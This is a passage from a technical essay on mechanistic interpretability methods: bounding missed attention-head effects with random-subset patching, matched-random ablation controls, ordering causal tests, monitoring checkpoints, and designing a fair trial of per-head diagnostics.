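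Kramár and colleagues propose patching random subsets of components as a check on AtP\*, their gradient method. Each run uses a random prompt pair and includes each component with probability $p$. For each rejected head, the researcher compares the average effect of the runs that included it with the average of those that didn't. If effects roughly add up, the difference between these averages, $\bar{e}_{\text{in}} - \bar{e}_{\text{out}}$, estimates the head's own effect. With 99% confidence, that effect is no larger than about

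$$|\bar{e}_{\text{in}} - \bar{e}_{\text{out}}| + 2.33 \times \text{standard error}$$

and the largest such value among the rejected heads is the bound for all of them.

Suppose a screen rejects 3,600 heads of an 80-layer model with 5,120 heads. The researcher patches random subsets of the rejected heads in 10,000 runs with $p = 0.02$, so each run patches about 72 heads and each head is in about 200 runs. If the measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits between runs, the standard error is

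$$0.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{9{,}800}} \approx 0.021$$

Even if no rejected head has any effect, the largest of the 3,600 differences will be about 0.08 by chance. The bound is then 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 logits. Patching each rejected head separately on 128 prompts would take 460,800 patched prompts, 46 times as many.

If the model's normal logit difference is 3.56, a bound of 0.13 is almost 4% of it, which is too high to rule out a missed head with a 2% effect. Four times as many runs would halve the bound to just below 2%.

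In GPT-2 small, a $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ screen with 90% recall rejects only 45 heads. The simplest check is to patch all 45, but then the screen saves no patching. Random subsets are more useful when there are thousands of rejected components. Kramár and colleagues used them to check the components outside AtP\*'s top 1,024 candidates. In one case where AtP\* had missed a large effect, the upper bound on missed effects fell to roughly that effect's size fairly early.

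The bound applies only to what a head does while most of the model is intact. A backup name mover could have a small effect in nearly every run, because the random subsets never include the name movers that the screen kept. To look for such heads, a researcher could repeat the sampling with the known circuit members ablated.

### Confirming the shortlist

Testing the shortlisted heads one at a time can wrongly rule out heads that belong to the circuit. In the 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to recall codewords, ablating the four flagged heads individually lowered accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, a total of 0.366, while ablating them together lowered it by 0.692. The smallest individual effect, from L0H3, was no larger than that of a random set of heads in the same layer.

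This doesn't prove that L0H3 belongs to the circuit, since the other three heads might account for the whole joint effect. Comparing an ablation of only those three with the ablation of all four would settle whether L0H3 belongs.

A group ablation also needs matched-random controls, which remove equally many other heads from the same layers. Huang computes a p-value from such controls as

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

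where $B$ is the number of random draws and $k$ is the number that do at least as much damage as the selected heads. With one draw, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5. With five it is 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

Xu considers one draw of the control sufficient if it has little effect, and recommends at least five otherwise. But a small effect in one draw can be luck, and one draw doesn't show whether repeats would give similar results. Accuracy stayed between 0.75% and 1.95% across eight repeats of the control in OLMo 1B, while repeats in Pythia 1B were erratic.

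Huang gets 1,000 draws for the control by resampling the single-head effects already measured, without running the model again. This control compares averages of individual effects, so it can't detect damage that appears only when several heads are ablated together. A control for a group ablation needs a new run for every draw.

The draws also have to avoid reusing heads. Three of Huang's five selected heads are in layer 0, and drawing a substitute for each independently could produce the same head three times, or one of the selected heads. Huang therefore draws without replacement from the unselected heads in the layer.

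In some layers, even a correct control will include circuit members. Half the heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small belong to the IOI circuit. If a screen selects three of those six, a third of the nine remaining heads are also members, so ablating a random sample of them will hurt task performance too, and the comparison will understate the importance of the selected heads.

The shortlist should be confirmed on different prompts from those used to select it. Suppose none of the 144 heads has any effect, but measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 logits. The five highest-scoring heads would still average about 0.11 logits on the selection prompts, but close to zero on new ones. Huang used 100 prompts for selection and 100 for measurement. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so noise had little influence on which heads ranked highest.

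However, both halves used the same template. A head that responds to a template's wording will respond to any prompt built from it, so testing on new templates is a stronger check than putting new words in the old one.

### Ordering the tests

A researcher can test heads in order of their score and stop when new circuit members become rare, instead of choosing a cut-off in advance. This still misses any members that come later in the order.

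A researcher could also use the model's weights to choose the order in which to test heads, without running a forward pass. For example, they could compute the singular values of each head's QK matrix, which measure how strongly its attention scores depend on different directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this matrix is 768 × 768 but has at most 64 nonzero singular values, which can be computed quickly from a 64 × 64 matrix. The researcher could then group heads with similar singular values, test a few from each group, and continue with the groups where those tests succeed.

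This order would be the same for IOI, Greater-Than and every other task until the first test results were available. It also leaves out the OV part. It is not yet known whether heads with similar singular values tend to belong to the same circuits, so for now this is only a possible way to order the search and does not justify excluding any head.

Researchers can also use early test results to correct the scores of heads they haven't tested yet. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes Guided-AP, which patches a few components, uses the results to estimate the systematic errors of attribution patching, and adjusts the remaining estimates. A researcher could do something similar with an attention statistic, for instance by raising the priority of heads in early layers if tests show that several of them matter despite low scores.

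### Many checkpoints and tasks

Attribution patching is hard to beat as a screen for one task in one model, but forward-only statistics are more attractive for monitoring many checkpoints. Xu saved 89 checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads. For each batch of prompts, patching every head at every checkpoint would take 12,816 runs. Attribution patching would take the equivalent of about 270 to 360 forward passes, and an attention statistic would take 89.

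The advantage of attention statistics over gradients grows when several measurements share the same prompts. One forward pass gives a head's attention to the previous token, the induction target and any number of other positions. Attribution patching needs a separate backward pass for each output the researcher wants to explain.

Xu used this kind of monitoring when the model's training data changed from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads had induction ratios of at least 50 before the change and after 8,000 further steps. This shows that the attention pattern was stable, but Xu's comparison didn't include ablations. Monitoring attention alone would have missed that OLMoE's L6H1 stayed important after losing its pattern. Patching every head at five of the 89 checkpoints would take 720 runs, about 6% of the number needed for all 89, and would show whether the statistic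 still tracks the causal effects.

### A fair trial

A fair trial of a per-head diagnostic would need the following:

1. **Several circuits and models.** The reference should be a complete single-head patching sweep for each task and model. Where a published circuit exists, it can serve as a second reference, with and without backup heads.
2. **Settings fixed in advance.** The researcher should choose the prompt format, token position and any cut-off on some circuits, and then test on others.
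3. **Strong rivals.** These should include random order, layer number, the change in each head's output between prompt sets, and attribution patching with the exact softmax calculation.
4. **A fixed testing budget.** The main result should be how many circuit members each method finds in a given number of causal tests, with the cost of the screen included.

With 30 tests on the IOI circuit, ranking heads by $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ and testing the top ones first would find about 11 of the 23 members, according to the bell-curve estimate. Testing the deepest heads first would also find about 11. Random order would find about five, and a perfect ranking all 23.

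Kramár and colleagues compare methods by a closely related measure, the number of forward passes, which they call the cost of verified recall. For example, if a screen takes two forward passes and ranks the three most important heads second, fifth and ninth, finding all three takes 2 + 9 = 11 passes. Someone who already knew the right order would need only three. To summarise a method in one number, they divide the number of passes it needs to find the top $K$ components by this ideal number, for each $K$, and take a weighted geometric mean of the ratios, with weights of $1/K$ so that long lists don't dominate.

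One circuit isn't enough to tell whether a diagnostic identifies circuit heads better than layer number does. Suppose the diagnostic's AUC is truly 0.05 higher than layer number's on average, and the measured difference varies between circuits with a standard deviation of 0.06. The trial would need about 11 circuits for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

A short literature search found no trial that meets these conditions. Mueller and colleagues' MIB is the closest, since it includes information flow routes among its methods, but it has no depth-only baseline or measure of how sharp attention is, and it doesn't report recall at a fixed budget. Kramár and colleagues measure how much compute it takes to reach a given recall, but only for gradient and patching methods. Andersen and colleagues report recall for four models and five tasks, but don't compare it with that of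 a gradient method or layer number.

MIB's public leaderboard accepts new methods and scores them on a hidden test set, so a researcher could submit an attention statistic now. But MIB puts circuits built from whole heads at a disadvantage, so a ranking that is excellent for choosing heads to patch could still score badly.

A better trial would need little compute. Under the same assumptions as the earlier compute estimates, patching all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 11 tasks, with 128 prompts of 100 tokens each, would take less than two GPU-hours.
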